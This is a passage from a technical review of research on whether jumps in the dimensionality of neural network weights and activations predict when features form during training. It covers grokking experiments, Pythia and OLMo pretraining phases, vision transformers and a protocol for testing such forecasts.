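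Mehendale and Chopra left out the first 4,000 steps because weight decay alone lowers the effective rank during that period. Weight decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at every step, so by step 4,000 the contribution of the initial random weights had shrunk to about 2 per cent of its original size. The effective rank fell to about 60 per cent of its starting value whether or not the network later grokked. A detector that covered the whole run could have flagged this drop as a jump.

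The table shows when several changes occurred relative to the step at which test accuracy reached 95 per cent, averaged over the 29 runs.

| Change in the transformer | Average timing |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss is halfway down | 1,966 steps before |
| Effective rank starts to fall | 1,888 steps before |
| Excluded loss is halfway up | 1,026 steps before |
| Number of directions the outputs depend on is halfway down (three of four matrices) | 740 to 960 steps before |
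| Effective rank falls fastest | 905 steps after |

The Fourier circuit was already about half formed, as measured by the restricted loss, when the effective rank began to fall. These two points are only 78 steps apart on average, and both vary by hundreds of steps between seeds, so the averages do not show which came first. But this compares the middle of the circuit's formation with the very start of the fall in rank. If we date the jump by the steepest point of the fall instead, it comes almost 2,900 steps after the circuit was half formed.

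The fall in dimensionality more closely matches the loss of memorised answers. As the excluded loss rose, the outputs came to depend on fewer directions. Keeping the outputs within 10 per cent of their original values took 27 to 53 directions in each weight matrix before the transition, and 8 to 13 afterwards. The later range fits the known mechanism, since the embedding used about four frequencies, which should require about eight directions. The fall therefore seems to mark the removal of memorised answers more than the arrival of Fourier features. If so, a network that learned the same features without memorising first might show no comparable fall.

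#### A later fall in a simpler network

The order was clearer in a simpler network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The effective rank of its first weight matrix rose slightly during memorisation and the transition, from 114.6 to about 116. It began to decline when test accuracy reached 95 per cent, at around step 12,600, but did not fall 1 per cent below its maximum until about step 19,000. The hidden units' responses had become periodic in their inputs long before then. In all 45 runs across three modular arithmetic tasks, compression, defined as this 1 per cent fall, came after the rise in accuracy.

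Most of the fall in this network depended on an optimiser setting. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of its gradient size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$. Late in training, the gradients were so small that $\epsilon$ made up most of this sum, and the updates became equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with different settings. With the original $\epsilon$, the effective rank fell from 115.1 to 104.8 by step 100,000. With an $\epsilon$ 100 times larger, it rose to 117.8. The original runs already had perfect test accuracy before this late fall, so performance on the task did not improve with it.

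In the same network, a measure based on accuracy suggested compression that had not happened. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number of directions in the first matrix needed to keep 99 per cent of test accuracy fell from 110 to 65. But the number needed to keep the outputs within 10 per cent stayed at about 122, nearly all of the directions. Fewer directions were enough to preserve the predictions because the margin by which the correct answer beat the best wrong one had grown from about 0.1 to 0.47. If deleting a direction reduces that margin by 0.2, the prediction flips at a margin of 0.1 but not at 0.47.

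#### Low rank from the start

Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether low rank causes grokking by limiting the rank of a transformer's weights throughout training. They factored a weight matrix as $W = AB$ with a small inner dimension. Because factoring can itself change the speed of training, they compared each limit with a full-rank product. Limiting the MLP's input weights to 32 directions barely changed the average step at which grokking occurred (14,350, compared with 14,100). Limits of 24 or 16 delayed grokking and made it less reliable, even though the finished network needs only 13 directions. Limiting the embedding's rank prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

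Having few directions from the start therefore does not speed up generalisation. But a rank limit imposes the end state early and does not prevent a fall in dimensionality that would otherwise occur, so this experiment cannot establish whether the fall itself contributes to generalisation.

#### Why simplification can lag behind fitting

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, offer an explanation for the delay between fitting the data and simplifying the solution. They prove that, under certain conditions, the time needed to reduce a deep linear network's training loss to $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Simplification is slower, taking a time that grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. For example, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ but multiplies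 a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ by 100.

In their model, weight decay creates the pressure to simplify. In a linear network with $L$ layers, weight decay on every layer amounts to penalising $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$, where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the whole network's combined matrix. Four singular values of 1 have the same sum of squares as a single value of 2, but with four layers their penalty is 4 rather than 1.4, so weight decay favours the solution with one direction.

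The theory fits the long gap between memorisation and compression in the transformer. But 63 per cent of the transformer's fall in effective rank came after test accuracy reached 95 per cent, so the network generalised before it had finished simplifying. The proofs also do not cover nonlinear networks in general. Tan and colleagues extend them to ReLU networks only for periods when each training example keeps the same units switched on.

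### Changes in the activations

Activations can change at a different time from weights. *Less is More* (2025) measured the activations in the last layer of a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 197. The researchers trained it on seven different shares of the sums, from 10 to 50 per cent, with five seeds for each. They sampled up to 3,000 token activations from the training data, estimated the intrinsic dimension around each one by applying TwoNN to its 64 nearest neighbours, and averaged the estimates. This mean local dimension can reveal changes that a single estimate for the whole sample would miss.

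The local dimension rose during the first few thousand training steps in every configuration. It then dropped markedly in the runs that grokked, all of which used more than 20 per cent of the data for training. Training accuracy was almost perfect in all runs, so it did not distinguish those that grokked from those that did not.

The paper claims that local dimension "anticipates the onset" of grokking, but it reports that the drop in dimension coincides with the start of the rise in validation accuracy. The drop therefore comes before accuracy is high, but not before it begins to improve. The measure has the practical advantage of needing neither labels nor validation data. But it may reflect more than the formation of the answer, because the sample mixes activations at the two numbers, the operation symbol and the equals sign. The study also compared the drop with accuracy, not with the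 formation of Fourier features.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found a gradual change in the activations before grokking. They studied modular addition, the composition of permutations and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on the sign of the product of three unknown inputs out of 40. Their critical dimension is the smallest number of random directions onto which the activations can be projected so that the classes remain linearly separable at least half the time. If it falls from 60 to 20, for example, the classes have become easier to separate, but the activations do not necessarily occupy fewer dimensions.

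They report that representations improved slowly and continuously while test accuracy was still low, after the readout had already adapted to the training examples. Gradual feature learning could therefore produce a sudden rise in accuracy once the representation is good enough for the readout to work on unseen inputs.

### A collapse at the start of training

Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, reports a change that comes much earlier than grokking. The first version of the study covered 120 combinations of task, difficulty and model size. It used eight tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and modular arithmetic, at three levels of difficulty, and transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters. A revised version added a sixth size. Every batch contained newly generated examples, so the experiment did not involve grokking.

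Billa calculated RankMe for the last layer's activations on 200 examples of each task. RankMe collapsed within the first 200 training steps and then slowly recovered. Its lowest value, averaged over the five sizes, differed between tasks.

| Task | Lowest RankMe (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 2.12 ± 0.17 |
| Addition | 3.93 ± 0.70 |
| Multiplication | 5.25 ± 2.18 |
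| Sorting | 6.16 ± 3.01 |

Billa suggests that activations on modular arithmetic collapse to about two dimensions because the solution can fit on a circle. But the networks were still thousands of steps from solving the task when the collapse occurred, and a working solution may use several circles, as Mehendale and Chopra's transformers did. The activations might instead vary in two directions that separate prompts by their length or by the number to divide by. Looking for Fourier features at the collapse would distinguish these explanations.

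The collapse was strongest in the last layer. In the four-layer model, the lowest RankMe for modular arithmetic was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. This suggests the layers close to the output specialise first, although early layers could still be learning features without losing dimensions. The effects of freezing either layer of a two-layer model during the collapse varied with the random seed, so the experiment did not establish a causal order.

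#### How often each measure came first

The first version of the study classified a measure as leading if its step-to-step changes best matched later changes in performance. In the smallest model, RankMe led in 86 per cent of cases. The effective rank of the Fisher matrix, which describes gradients on individual examples, led in about 62 per cent, and the rank of the gradient covariance in about 50 per cent. The curvature of the loss, measured by the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian matrix, led in 17 per cent. The local learning coefficient led in none of the 24 cases. RankMe's figure fell to 25 per cent in the 25-million-parameter model, largely because easy tasks emerged during the collapse itself.

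The revision uses a simpler criterion, which counts RankMe as leading if its lowest point comes before the network reaches 50 per cent accuracy. This happened in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random seed, although another table in the paper gives 89 per cent for two of the sizes.

Despite this perfect score, the collapse gives little indication of when an ability will emerge. It occurred by about step 200 in models of every size, but in the first version of the study, medium-difficulty modular arithmetic emerged at step 16,000 in the smallest model and step 4,500 in the largest. RankMe's later rise came closer to when the ability emerged. For addition, RankMe reached 8 to 12 before the network could do the task, but it rose gradually, and it had more time to recover on harder tasks.

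The depth of the collapse distinguished hard tasks from easy ones in 88 per cent of comparisons, but anyone who knew the tasks could have done the same. When the order in which two tasks emerged changed with model size, the depth of the collapse predicted the reversal only 26 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

A collapse followed by a recovery in stable rank is not necessary for learning. *Representations Have Trajectories* describes 4,084 networks trained to reproduce a linear function of known rank from 32 examples. Stable rank collapsed and recovered in 187 of them, and 83 per cent of those reached a training loss below 0.001, compared with 27 per cent of the others. But of the 1,206 networks that reached that loss, 1,051 (about 87 per cent) did not show the pattern at the recorded epochs. The study measured success by training loss, not by the presence of features.

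#### The same measure in Pythia

Billa also applied RankMe to three Pythia language models, using seven sets of 16 to 200 inputs for abilities such as grammar, factual recall and arithmetic. In the two smaller models, RankMe fell 50 to 75 per cent by steps 64 to 128 and then partly recovered. Changes in RankMe did not reliably come before changes in performance. They came after them in the 160-million-parameter model, and the order was inconsistent in the 410-million-parameter model.

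In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the first version of the study found a steady decline between steps 50,000 and 80,000, with no distinct signal at about step 65,000, when arithmetic performance is known to change. The revision reports that the early collapse preceded one hard ability by about 49,000 steps, a gap long enough to fit almost any account of how the ability formed.

Billa attributes the weaker result to the training data, because Pythia learns many overlapping abilities from ordinary text. Small test sets may also have contributed by making RankMe noisier. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean we cannot assume that the clear order in the small tasks also holds in language models.

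### A rise in a gradient measure

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition* reports a rise rather than a fall, but in a very different quantity from the others. Its main experiments train small networks on XOR (addition modulo 2) and evaluate them on the same four inputs, which are the only ones possible. Training and evaluation accuracy therefore jump together, so this is not grokking in the usual sense.

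The study connects the network's parameters in an artificial graph. Parameters with large gradients pass part of their gradient on to their neighbours, which may then pass some on in turn. If $s_{\max}$ is the size of the largest such cascade in a network with $N$ parameters, the effective dimensionality $D$ comes from the relation

$$s_{\max} \sim N^D.$$

$D$ therefore measures how cascades grow with network size, not the number of directions in the activations. Calculating it requires networks of several sizes.

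Across eight network sizes with six seeds each, $D$ rose from 0.90 before the accuracy jump to 1.20 after it. From the smallest network (81 parameters) to the largest (2,001), the largest cascade would grow about 18-fold at $D = 0.90$ and 47-fold at $D = 1.20$. Random gradients gave a $D$ of about 1 on several kinds of graph, so graph structure alone does not explain the change.

The rise in $D$ occurred around the same time as the accuracy jump, but the order is uncertain. The study recorded gradients every 10 epochs, and networks of different sizes made the jump anywhere from epoch 12 to epoch 134, so an estimate of $D$ at one epoch can combine networks that have made the jump with networks that have not. Splitting each run at its own jump confirms that the gradients differ before and after it, but doesn't show whether $D$ or accuracy changed first. The study cites a companion experiment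 that found the same pattern in a transformer learning addition modulo 59. Neither result shows whether interpretable features formed when $D$ rose.

### Why the results disagree

The studies compare different changes with different events, as the table shows.

| Study | Change | Runs or cases | Compared with | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Fall in effective rank of weights | 29 runs that grokked | 95% test accuracy | Starts before, steepest after |
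| Mehendale and Chopra, simpler network | Fall in effective rank of weights | 45 runs | 95% test accuracy | After |
| *Less is More* | Fall in local intrinsic dimension of activations | 35 runs | Start of rise in validation accuracy | At the same time |
| Billa, revised version | Early minimum in RankMe of activations | 54 hard cases | 50% accuracy | Before |
| *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition* | Rise in gradient exponent $D$ | 48 runs | Jump in accuracy on the training examples | Around the same time |

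Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the dimensionality of different things. The dimensionality of activations could fall early in training and the dimensionality of weights could fall late, both in the same network.

The threshold used to define onset matters just as much. In the revision, Billa tested this with the log-probability of the correct answer, which often improves long before accuracy does. For hard tasks in the 85-million-parameter model, RankMe's minimum never came before onset when the threshold was a quarter of the total improvement. It came before onset in 22 per cent of cases when the threshold was half the improvement, and in all cases when it was 90 per cent.

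The point at which accuracy crosses a threshold cannot show when the features formed. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank began to fall before accuracy reached 95 per cent, but the restricted loss shows that much of the Fourier circuit was already in place when the fall began. It would be reasonable to call the fall an early warning of grokking if it helped to predict the later rise in accuracy, but not an early warning of the features, which probably formed before it.

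Even a test for the right kind of feature can give false positives. Mehendale and Chopra used a score that rises as a unit's weights approach a single wave. The score rose before most networks grokked, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five simpler networks trained on random labels. A few periodic weights are therefore not enough to show that a network has a working circuit for addition, so the restricted loss is a better measure of when the circuit formed.

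A change in geometry can also be the appearance of an interpretable feature. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. As its predictions became accurate, the network came to represent the number of characters in the line as a position along a one-dimensional curve. That position is a feature a person can name, so the result goes beyond comparing dimensionality with accuracy. But because the curve is itself the feature, its appearance is not independent evidence that a jump in dimensionality predicts an interpretable feature.

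Modular addition allows a stricter comparison. Researchers could measure the participation ratio of the activations and the restricted loss at the same closely spaced checkpoints, then repeat the runs with enough training data to avoid memorisation. If the Fourier circuit still formed but the participation ratio no longer fell, the original fall would suggest that the network was forgetting memorised answers rather than learning new features.

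## Evidence from language and vision models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so studies of larger networks mostly compare dimensionality with what the model can do. The public Pythia checkpoints allow a more direct comparison because separate studies have measured dimensionality and feature formation in Pythia models.

### Collapse, expansion and consolidation

Li and colleagues tracked the last layer's effective rank during the pretraining of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two of AI2's OLMo-2 models, with one and seven billion parameters. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The decay exponent α moved in the opposite direction, as expected.

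| Phase (and the paper's name for it) | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse ("warmup") | Falls rapidly | The learning rate climbs to its maximum |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences |
| Consolidation ("compression-seeking") | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rises |

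Li and colleagues plot these phases but give no step numbers or token counts for the boundaries. In their sample outputs, the larger OLMo-2 model repeated itself at step 1,000, after about five billion of its four trillion training tokens, describing a sky that was "dark, dark, dark" or a room that was "very large, very large". Li and colleagues link this repetition to the collapse. By step 920,000, the model wrote coherent short stories.

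The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that a Pythia model and an ∞-gram model assign to answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed it there. In practice, 89 per cent of these endings had at most five tokens. In all five Pythia models tested, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the score rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

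The link between consolidation and long-range dependencies rests on less direct evidence. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the consolidation. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of the gain came during the consolidation. Li and colleagues argue that TriviaQA requires a model to use information from a longer stretch of text than SciQ does. But the tests also differ in format, because a model picks one of four options in SciQ and has to produce the answer itself in TriviaQA. Its TriviaQA score can therefore stay near zero while the right answer gradually becomes more probable, and then rise steeply without any abrupt change inside the model.

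Across each model's checkpoints, SciQ accuracy tended to be higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. But accuracy also rose while the representation was expanding, so these correlations don't show that compression improves accuracy. Any two quantities that drift steadily for most of training will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

Another experiment suggests that the directions with the most variance matter little. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions of Pythia-1B's representation, its SciQ accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.23, about chance level. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.85. They conclude that a measure of dimensionality should include the whole spectrum. A jump in stable rank or participation ratio, which depend mostly on the largest directions, could therefore leave the information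 needed for a task almost unchanged.

The sequence may continue beyond three phases, as the larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training. During post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the effective rank of an eight-billion-parameter Tülu model rose steadily while the model learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After that last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems when allowed 16 attempts each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in its answers. They did not test whether particular features appeared or disappeared at any stage, and they call their findings "primarily correlational".

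### A toy model with the same phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues studied a linear network that assigns inputs to classes, which stand for the possible next tokens. Let $f$ be its representation, with one row per input, and $W$ the readout that turns each row into scores for the classes. The matrix $A$ contains the prediction errors, which are the probabilities the network assigns to each class, minus 1 for the correct class. With a small learning rate $\eta$, training follows

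$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\eta A W^{\top}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta f^{\top}A.$$

Each equation contains the other matrix, so the representation changes fastest where the readout is already strong, and vice versa. If the two start out balanced ($f^{\top}f = WW^{\top}$), they stay balanced and share the same directions. The strength $\sigma_i$ of each direction then obeys

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = c_i\,\sigma_i,$$

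where $c_i$ depends on the learning rate and on how closely the current errors line up with that direction. Strong directions therefore tend to gain the most. The most common class limits how large $c_i$ can be at the start, so the network learns common tokens before rare ones.

In the simulations, the common classes first move apart while the directions of the representation and the readout align. The representation then expands, predictions for common classes become more confident, and effective rank rises. Finally, the rare classes begin to separate. The network has fewer dimensions than classes, so it must reuse its existing directions. After about 200 steps, the largest direction grows faster than the second largest, which lowers effective rank.

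Effective rank can fall without any direction shrinking, as with the doubled variance in the earlier table of measures. In this toy model, a researcher who expected new distinctions to raise dimensionality would therefore look for the rare classes in the wrong phase.

The growth equation alone does not explain the consolidation. If $c_i$ were the same for every direction, all of them would grow by the same percentage and effective rank would not change. Effective rank falls only while the errors make the largest direction grow by a greater percentage than the others, which depends on the data. Li and colleagues found that the consolidation disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the network had enough dimensions for all of them, or when they replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, with squared error.

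These controls identify conditions under which the toy model compresses, but they do not show that language models compress for the same reason. The analysis assumes that learning about one input never affects another, which is clearly false for text. The toy model also receives no context, so it goes through the same geometric phases without learning any long-range dependencies. The consolidation in a language model might therefore result from rare tokens and limited space, while long-range ability improves at the same time for other reasons.

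### A phase diagram for Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, offer more precise dates for one model. They used 96 long documents, taken equally from books, scientific papers and government reports. For each layer they calculated two numbers per document and took the median over documents. One is $d_C$, the participation ratio of the token activations within the document. The other, $u$, measures how far the document stands apart from the others, relative to the variation within it. If $C$ is the covariance of the token activations within a document, and $\delta$ is the distance and direction from the average of all the other documents to that document's average, then

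$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}.$$

Before calculating either number, Song and colleagues discarded the first 16 tokens, the last token, and any token whose activation vector was more than eight times as long as the median. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain their results.

Song and colleagues measured the participation ratio at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. In the deeper half of the network, the ratio dropped sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again late. Its median over the checkpoints from step 6,000 onwards was 79, but by the end of training it was 27. This pattern resembles the three phases Li and colleagues found in effective rank, although they measured variation among the last tokens of different texts, while Song and colleagues measured variation among tokens within a document.

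Song and colleagues also plotted $u$ against $d_C$ and marked the region where the deeper layers of eight other trained models ended up. Almost none of Pythia's deep-layer points lay in this region at step 256, but the vast majority did at step 512. At step 256, a layer also tended to move the activations across the diagram in the same direction as the previous layer had, but this tendency had almost disappeared by step 512. Song and colleagues interpret the shift between these checkpoints as a phase transition, though it could have taken up to 256 steps because Pythia has no public checkpoint in between.

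The untrained network is an exception, because at step 0, 89 per cent of its deep-layer points already lay in the region typical of trained models. Song and colleagues still classify it as untrained because its activations kept drifting in one direction from layer to layer. A network's position on the diagram, and hence its participation ratio, is therefore not enough to tell whether it has learned anything.

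#### The comparison with probe accuracy

Song and colleagues compared the timing with probe accuracy, but they did not train probes at the Pythia checkpoints. They used a substitute,

$$E = \frac{u}{\sqrt{d_C}+u},$$

which is approximately the average cosine similarity between two tokens from the same document. $E$ rose early in training, then fell back slightly and levelled off. They liken this to an older study of the language model RoBERTa, in which probes for linguistic knowledge became accurate early in pretraining.

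The resemblance is weak evidence that features form when dimensionality changes. Across the layers of five finished models, a higher $E$ went with greater accuracy at identifying which document a token came from. But the comparison was not across training steps, and recognising a document is different from detecting a feature such as grammatical number. $E$ also depends on the participation ratio. If $u$ stays at 1 while $d_C$ falls from 100 to 25, $E$ rises from 0.09 to 0.17 even though the documents are no further apart relative to the variation within them. Part of the early rise in $E$ could therefore simply reflect the early drop in dimensionality.

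### Training steps and layers

A "phase" in this literature can be a period of training or a range of layers. Song and colleagues found that in finished models, the participation ratio rose slightly over the first layers and then declined gradually. They relate this to several reports that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls with depth, including work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, whose "high-dimensional abstraction phase" is a range of layers in a trained network. Recanatesi and colleagues described an earlier version of the idea in image networks in 2019, with expansion in early layers and compression in later ones.

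Intrinsic dimension can vary across layers without changing during training, and it can change during training without varying across layers. If the early, middle and late layers of a network have intrinsic dimensions of 10, 25 and 12 at every checkpoint, the network has a high-dimensional phase across its layers but no jump during training. If all three layers instead rise from 10 to 20 between two checkpoints, there is a jump but no such phase. A peak in the middle layers of a trained network therefore doesn't show when any feature emerged.

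Tracking only one layer could also create a false jump. If the layer with the highest dimension moved from the eighth to the tenth during training, the tenth layer's dimension would rise even if the highest value in the network had not changed. This is less likely in Li and colleagues' study because they found agreement between layers.

### Do the phases coincide with feature formation?

The available dates for Pythia give a rough chronology.

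| Event | Training steps | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe reaches its early low point (Billa) | 64 to 128 | 160 million and 410 million |
| Deep layers move into the region typical of trained models (Song and colleagues) | 256 to 512 | 1.4 billion |
| Most new crosscoder features begin to form (Ge and colleagues) | Around 1,000 | 160 million and 6.9 billion |
| Induction features appear (Ge and colleagues) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 6.9 billion |

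If all Pythia models developed on the same schedule, dimensionality would collapse first, then start to recover, and most features would form during this expansion. That order would also fit the memorisation results. Ge and colleagues found that the models matched the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent pairs before most features formed. The ∞-gram comparison mostly involves longer sequences, which the models match later. During the expansion, the models could therefore be both memorising sequences and forming features.

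However, these measurements cannot establish whether the changes in dimensionality coincide with the emergence of features. Li and colleagues covered both model sizes that Ge and colleagues used, but did not give step numbers for the phases. The studies that do give step numbers used other sizes, except that Billa included the 160-million-parameter model but tested it on small sets. Ge and colleagues also trained their crosscoders on middle layers, while Li and colleagues focused on the last layer. Layers throughout a network can go through a similar sequence of phases without all changing at the same step.

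Even if the 1.4-billion-parameter model formed its features on the schedule in the table, the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the shift Song and colleagues report came just before those features or more than 700 steps earlier.

Even with more precise dates, the evidence would be weaker than the number of features suggests. Thousands of features begin to form in the same short period, and each run has only one early collapse and recovery in dimensionality, so the match in timing is closer to one observation than to thousands of independent ones. The shared learning-rate schedule could still be the cause if the order were the same in every model size.

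A small experiment could answer much of this. Training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to step 1,000 takes about two billion tokens. Researchers could save a checkpoint every ten steps, measure effective rank and train a crosscoder on the same layer, then repeat the run with a longer warm-up. If the expansion then occurred at a different step but the features still emerged at the same one, the two would have coincided only because of the original warm-up schedule.

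### TRACE and artificial sentences

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using a made-up language, because they know the grammatical role of every word. In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) generated 25,000 sentences from abstract event frames, which assign roles such as agent (who acts) and patient (who is acted upon). The words are arbitrary tokens such as "noun3", so a model has to learn the roles from how the tokens are used. The researchers trained transformers with one, two and three layers and saved checkpoints frequently.

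At each checkpoint, they estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and averaged it over the layers. They also measured the curvature of the loss, which describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. Their score is

$$\mathcal{C}(H) = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H)}{\sqrt{r_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $r_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective rank of that matrix, not of the activations. The score is high when the loss is sharply curved in a few directions.

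Intrinsic dimension rose and then stabilised in all three models, while curvature peaked and then declined. Aljaafari and colleagues place the transition where the two curves cross, which is around step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. The pattern persisted when they removed the feedforward blocks or left only one attention head, although the curves became less stable in some models.

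The point where the curvature and dimension curves cross is a poor way to date a transition, because the two quantities have no common unit. Suppose that curvature is 100, 50, 20 and 10 at four successive checkpoints, while dimension is 5, 8, 12 and 14. The curves cross between the third and fourth checkpoints. Rescaling the curvature axis to halve every value moves the crossing to between the second and third, although the network has not changed. Recording when dimension starts to rise and when it levels off would avoid this problem.

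The probe results are mixed. In the three-layer model, the probes' average confidence in the semantic categories dipped and became more erratic in the middle layer at the crossing point. It rose in the top layer at about the same time and remained stable in the bottom one. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that information was moving from the middle layer to the top one. Probes on untrained networks performed at or near chance, so the categories were not readable before training. But a probe can become more confident without being right more often, and a transfer between layers would move a feature rather than create one.

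The model learned to produce tokens of the right semantic category much earlier, while its internal representations were still reorganising. Dating the categories by the model's outputs would therefore place them well before the internal changes. Aljaafari and colleagues had also expected mutual information, a measure of how much the activations reveal about the input, to fall at the transition. It fluctuated too much to be useful, so they left it out of their main results. They do not claim that the geometric changes cause the linguistic ones.

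*Geometric signatures of compositionality across a language model's lifetime*, by Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues (2024), links intrinsic dimension to the linguistic features that models learn during training on ordinary text. Compositionality is how a sentence's meaning depends on its words and the way they combine. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the work as correlating geometric compression with the acquisition of linguistic information. Such a correlation supports a connection between dimension and language learning, but does not show whether individual features form at jumps in dimension.

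### A steady rise in vision transformers

Vision transformers do not seem to follow the three phases. In the network that Kapil and Upla trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, effective rank and participation ratio increased in nearly every layer. The entropy of the spectrum rose quickly, then more slowly. The increase was greatest for the summary token the network uses to classify the image, and smallest in the layers that turn image patches into vectors. The share of variance along the largest direction fell over the same period.

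Intrinsic dimension estimated with TwoNN also rises in this type of network and then levels off. The representations in different layers become less similar, which suggests that the layers specialise. Both changes are gradual, so there is no jump to compare with a feature's onset. The dimension may still have collapsed and recovered within the first epoch, which Kapil and Upla would have missed because they took their measurements at the end of each epoch.

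Kapil and Upla consider three explanations for the rise. The tokens of an image may become more different from one another, the network may add directions for new meaningful features, or it may reorganise the information it already has so that its units overlap less. The first looks less likely to be the whole explanation, since strong relationships between tokens persist throughout training in this type of network. Kapil and Upla did not test for features, which would be necessary to choose between the other two. Their covariance matrices do become more nearly diagonal, meaning that the units vary more independently, but either explanation would produce this.

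The vision transformer's lack of a consolidation phase fits the toy model of Li and colleagues. The transformer has 384 dimensions for 100 classes, so many classes don't have to share a few directions, whereas a language model has far more possible tokens than dimensions. Training the same transformer with fewer than 100 dimensions, and with some classes much rarer than others, would test this explanation. If effective rank then rose and fell, probes could show whether the rare classes became distinguishable during the fall, as they do in the toy model.

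## Testing whether jumps forecast features

The comparisons so far come from finished runs, where researchers could see the whole dimensionality curve and knew when the network had learned its task. A forecaster has to decide whether a bend is a jump before seeing the rest of the curve, and predict a feature without knowing whether one will form. A researcher who starts from a known event and inspects enough curves will almost always find one that changed before it, so an early jump in a finished run is only a reason to attempt a forecast.

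### A forecasting protocol

The researcher starts by writing out the full forecast, including the layer, the measure, the jump detector, the feature test and the time window. For example, the forecast might be that if the participation ratio of layer 6 changes by more than 10 per cent within 50 steps, a probe for at least one feature on a given list will reach 90 per cent accuracy within the next 500 steps. Changing any part of the forecast after seeing the results makes a chance match more likely.

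The detector must use only readings already taken. The break statistic for a given step needs a later reading, so its alarm always comes after the bend, and a change-point test that splits the whole curve can't run until training ends. The event also needs a careful definition. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) first dated an ability to the step at which it reached half of its maximum in that run. A late outlier in one run raised the maximum and made the date wrong, so Howe switched to a fixed level.

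The next step is to tune the thresholds on one group of runs and score the forecast once on another. All checkpoints from a run have to go in the same group, because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that splitting them would give the tuning information about the test group. New seeds are the easiest test, while new tasks and model sizes show whether the forecast works outside the conditions used for tuning.

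Scoring a detector takes at least three figures: lead time, missed onsets and false alarms. Lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the onset it predicts. A missed onset has no alarm in the window before it, and a false alarm has no onset in the window after it. Any one of these figures is easy to improve if another is allowed to get worse. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at every reading misses no onsets but raises many false alarms. False alarms are hard to measure if the feature forms in every run, so Howe trained some networks that could not acquire the relevant ability.

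The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Barez and colleagues describe work by Stella Biderman and colleagues on forecasting whether a language model will memorise a particular text. Biderman's group put avoiding misses first, because a miss can mean training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute. When jumps are used to forecast features, a false alarm also does little harm if it only triggers an extra checkpoint, but it does more if it halts training.

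Finally, the researcher compares the forecast with simpler ones based on the loss, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the number of steps so far. One model could use these signals to estimate, at each checkpoint, the probability that a listed feature will appear in the next 500 steps. A second model could use the same signals plus dimensionality. Dimensionality has forecasting value only if the second model is more accurate on the unseen runs.

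Step count can be a strong rival to jumps in dimensionality as a predictor. Howe tested five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and all five abruptly learned to copy repeated sequences at about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000. Anyone who had seen this in one model could have forecast it in the other four without looking inside them. PolyPythias, which has ten seeds per model size, would allow a better test only if the timing differs between seeds by more than the gap between checkpoints.

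### How many matches chance produces

Imagine a run of 20,000 steps with 40 jumps and 25 feature onsets, 15 of which fall within 100 steps of a jump. A match for 60 per cent of the features looks impressive. But the window around each jump is 200 steps wide, so if no windows overlap, they cover 8,000 steps, or 40 per cent of training. Onsets scattered at random would therefore produce 10 matches on average. If the onsets are independent, the probability of 15 or more is

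$$\sum_{k=15}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{25-k}\approx 0.034.$$

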